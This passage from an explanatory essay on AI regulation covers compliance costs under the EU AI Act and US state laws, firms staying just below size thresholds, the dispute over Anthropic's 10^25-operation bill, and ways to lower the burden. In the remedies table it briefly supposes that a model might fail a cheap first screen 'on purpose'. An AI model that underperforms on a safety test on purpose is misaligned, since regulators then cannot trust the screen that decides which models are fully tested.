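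The Commission's impact assessment put the cost for the same system at only €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that it complies. Users would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. Much of the difference comes from how much of the work a careful developer would do anyway. Companies that already document their software pay little extra, and only those that have never done so pay the full cost.

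The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes strict technology regulation, used the higher figures to calculate in 2021 that a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000, or 4% of turnover, for one high-risk system. Researchers at CEPS objected that this assumed a company with none of the required processes in place. Their objection is fair for an established maker of medical devices, which needs a quality management system anyway, but weaker for a ten-person start-up selling recruitment software, which is probably the company in the example.

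All of these figures are forecasts, and nobody can compare them with what firms spent because the high-risk duties have not started. There seems to be no comparable estimate for the duties on frontier models, either in the EU or under the American state laws. As a rough guide based on staff time, if a developer needs five specialists for testing, security and reporting, and each costs $400,000 a year, the total is $2 million a year.

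Much of that cost is fixed. A safety framework takes about as long to write for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million, and a test for dangerous biology skills costs the same whoever trained the model. The cost therefore tends to take a larger share of revenue at companies that earn less.

| Yearly revenue | $2 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% |
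| $200 million | 1% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $2 billion | 0.1% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% |

California requires a full framework only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a fixed cost of $2 million would be less than 0.4% of revenue for any company in that tier. A legislator can set such a cut-off by dividing the fixed cost by the largest acceptable share of revenue. If that share were 1%, the cut-off would be $200 million.

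The penalties can favour large firms too. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 million, that is 75% of a year's turnover. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and is unlikely to impose the maximum on such a firm, but the firm's investors and insurers may still worry about it.

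Customers and potential users bear part of the cost of compliance. The developer may pass some of it on through higher prices, or delay a release, which hurts people who would have benefited from the model. Small developers can't raise prices as easily when they compete with large ones whose compliance cost per customer is negligible.

### Staying just below the line

Firms sometimes avoid a threshold by staying small. In France, many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees, including the duty to share profits with staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that French firms cluster just below that number and are much rarer just above it. It estimated that the laws cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. Some of the clustering may exist only in the reported figures, since a company can leave a few people out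 of its official headcount more easily than it can do without them.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the accounting rules for companies listed in the United States, but regulators gave companies more time to comply if outside investors held less than $75 million of their shares. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that companies near this threshold invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders, apparently to stay below it.

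AI developers whose plans slightly exceed a compute threshold could also avoid it with little delay. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations and a developer cuts a planned run from 1.05 × 10^25 to 0.99 × 10^25. If training methods become six times as efficient each year, that 6% cut sets the developer back about twelve days. A developer that planned to use twice the threshold would fall behind by about four and a half months, which is a serious handicap in this market. Avoidance should therefore be common only among developers close to the threshold.

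So far there is no clear sign of such clustering in AI. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10^26 operations, but many were far below it, and the company has asked for a lower threshold, so better methods are a more natural explanation than avoidance. Clustering would also be hard to detect from outside, and only the developers' own records would settle the question. With an error of a factor of 2.2, an outside estimate could place a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 operations anywhere between 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25, so a cluster just below a threshold would look spread out.

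### The dispute over the 10^25 bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 operations. David Sacks replied on X that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. He argued that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, he added that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than smaller rivals, EconoTimes reports.

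The first claim can be checked by pricing a training run. A run of 10^25 operations takes about seven million hours on one of Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, excluding failed runs, experiments and salaries. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said it cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which fits this calculation. Few start-ups spend that much on one run, and most build on models that other companies have trained.

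Sacks's word "eventually" is easier to defend. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost about $3.5 million after four years. Many more companies could afford that, and their models would probably be far behind the frontier by then. Much would also depend on the law's other details. If it added the original developer's compute to the total of anyone who fine-tuned the model, thousands of firms could cross the threshold at once.

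The investment firm a16z had made a similar objection to SB 1047, the earlier Californian bill, in an interview with its partner Anjney Midha. He argued that better algorithms and cheaper computing would soon make a threshold of 10^26 operations cover many ordinary models. Only cheaper computing has that effect, since better algorithms let developers train capable models with fewer operations, which takes those models below the threshold.

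Sacks's second claim, about who can absorb the costs, follows from the fact that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's budget. Fortune (2026) reports that he had gone further that summer and accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it could easily follow. Plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, as the magazine points out in its headline, but an industry can thrive while its small firms disappear, and Sacks was complaining about the effect on small firms.

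Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its rivals. That weakens the accusation about its motives but doesn't refute the point about costs, because a company can be subject to a rule more often than its competitors and still hardly notice the expense. Anthropic has publicly asked that the 10^25 threshold apply only to large developers, so a firm definition of "large" would resolve most of Sacks's objection.

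According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates attacked the same bill from the other side, arguing that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it. The government would have had to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) puts the threshold at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

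The bill set a low threshold for covering companies and a very high one for blocking their models. Sacks objected to the low threshold and the safety advocates to the high one, so a revision could in principle satisfy both by covering fewer companies and making it easier to block their models. But that revision would miss more of the efficient models that Anthropic had in mind when it chose 10^25.

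### What the EU changed in 2026

The EU dealt with similar complaints by amending the AI Act before most of its high-risk duties had started. The main changes concern dates:

- The duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- The duties for AI in products that already have EU safety rules start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.
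- Providers whose systems were already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-made content in a way that machines can detect.

The original Act already let small and medium-sized companies use simpler documentation and capped some of their fines at a lower level. The amendments extend several of these benefits to "small mid-caps", which are companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. A company that grows past the old limit of 250 employees can therefore keep some benefits it would previously have lost, but it loses them when it reaches 750.

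Although other changes loosened the law, Parliament and the Council added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. They also rejected a Commission proposal to stop registering systems whose providers consider them exempt from the high-risk tier. The compute threshold for general-purpose models remained at 10^25.

Business critics complained that little had changed apart from the dates. They are largely right about the cost of compliance. If a company has to spend €300,000 on a quality management system, delaying that by 16 months saves it about €19,000 at an interest rate of 5%. It also avoids 16 months of running costs, about €95,000 on the CEPS figures. After December 2027, it pays the same as it would have under the old law.

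The delay has a practical benefit not counted in this sum. The European standards that explain how to meet the high-risk requirements were not ready, and a company that built its processes without them might have had to rebuild them later. Small firms gain most from waiting because they can least afford to do the work twice. But the people affected by the systems bear the burden of the delay. A job applicant whom a faulty tool rejects in 2027 will not have had the protection that the Act was due to provide from August 2026.

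### Ways to lower the burden

Legislators can reduce the cost of a threshold in several ways, but each lets some dangerous systems through.

| Remedy | Who benefits most | Which dangerous systems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual duties | Developers just above a line | Systems on a low step that need strong safeguards |
| Revenue exemption | Small and new companies | Powerful models from firms with few sales |
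| Cheap first screen | Developers of weak models | Models that fail the first test by accident or on purpose |
| Later review | Developers of models that have become ordinary | Models that do harm before the review, or leave the tier too early |
| Line relative to the largest run | Developers behind the frontier, and the regulator | Dangerous models that the frontier has overtaken |

**Gradual duties** replace one large step with several small ones, so a developer has less to gain from stopping just below any of them. Suppose that keeping a system x% smaller than its developer would like costs $20,000 × x². Developers would shrink their systems by up to 10% to avoid a single $2 million step, but by at most 5% to avoid any one of four $500,000 steps. With four steps to avoid, more developers would adjust, but each would lose much less. If systems are spread evenly over the range, the total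 loss from avoidance is half as large. Each added step also brings another definition to dispute and another chance to misclassify a system, so a regulator wouldn't want dozens of them.

Since 2020, France has instead given companies a grace period, so many duties apply only once a company has had at least 50 employees for five years in a row. A similar grace period would suit a duty to set up a complaints office, but not a duty to protect a model against theft, because five years is longer than the time since ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

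A revenue exemption is the most precise way to relieve firms that can't afford the fixed cost, but it is also the option that matches the danger least, because a small company's model can help an attacker as much as a large company's can. California's approach is a reasonable compromise because its small frontier developers still have to publish a basic report. A legislator could also keep the tests for small firms and have the state pay for them. At $500,000 per model, testing 20 models a year would cost $10 million.

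Cheap first screens save the most money for the least extra risk, if they work. Running the full tests on 100 models at $500,000 each would cost $50 million. If a $20,000 screen cleared 80 of them, the total would be $12 million, with $2 million for screening all 100 models and $10 million for fully testing the other 20. A company with $20 million in revenue whose model passed the screen would spend 0.1% of its revenue instead of 2.5%.

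The risk of relying on the screen depends on how often it misses a model that belongs in the top tier. If five of the 100 models belong there and the screen has a 10% chance of missing each one, it will miss 0.5 models on average. Saving $38 million is then worthwhile only if a missed model causes less than $76 million in harm. The harm from unfair treatment of job applicants might fall below that figure, but the harm from a biological weapon would not, and the regulator would then need either a better screen or the full tests for every model that crosses the compute line.

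Later review lets a regulator raise a threshold that has begun to catch ordinary models, but officials must also be able to lower it. Timing is the main difficulty. If open models that run at home are no more than a year behind the frontier, people may have already downloaded a model with a new capability by the time a yearly review considers it. It is therefore safer to leave exemptions until a regularly scheduled review but give officials the power to act on new dangers at any time.
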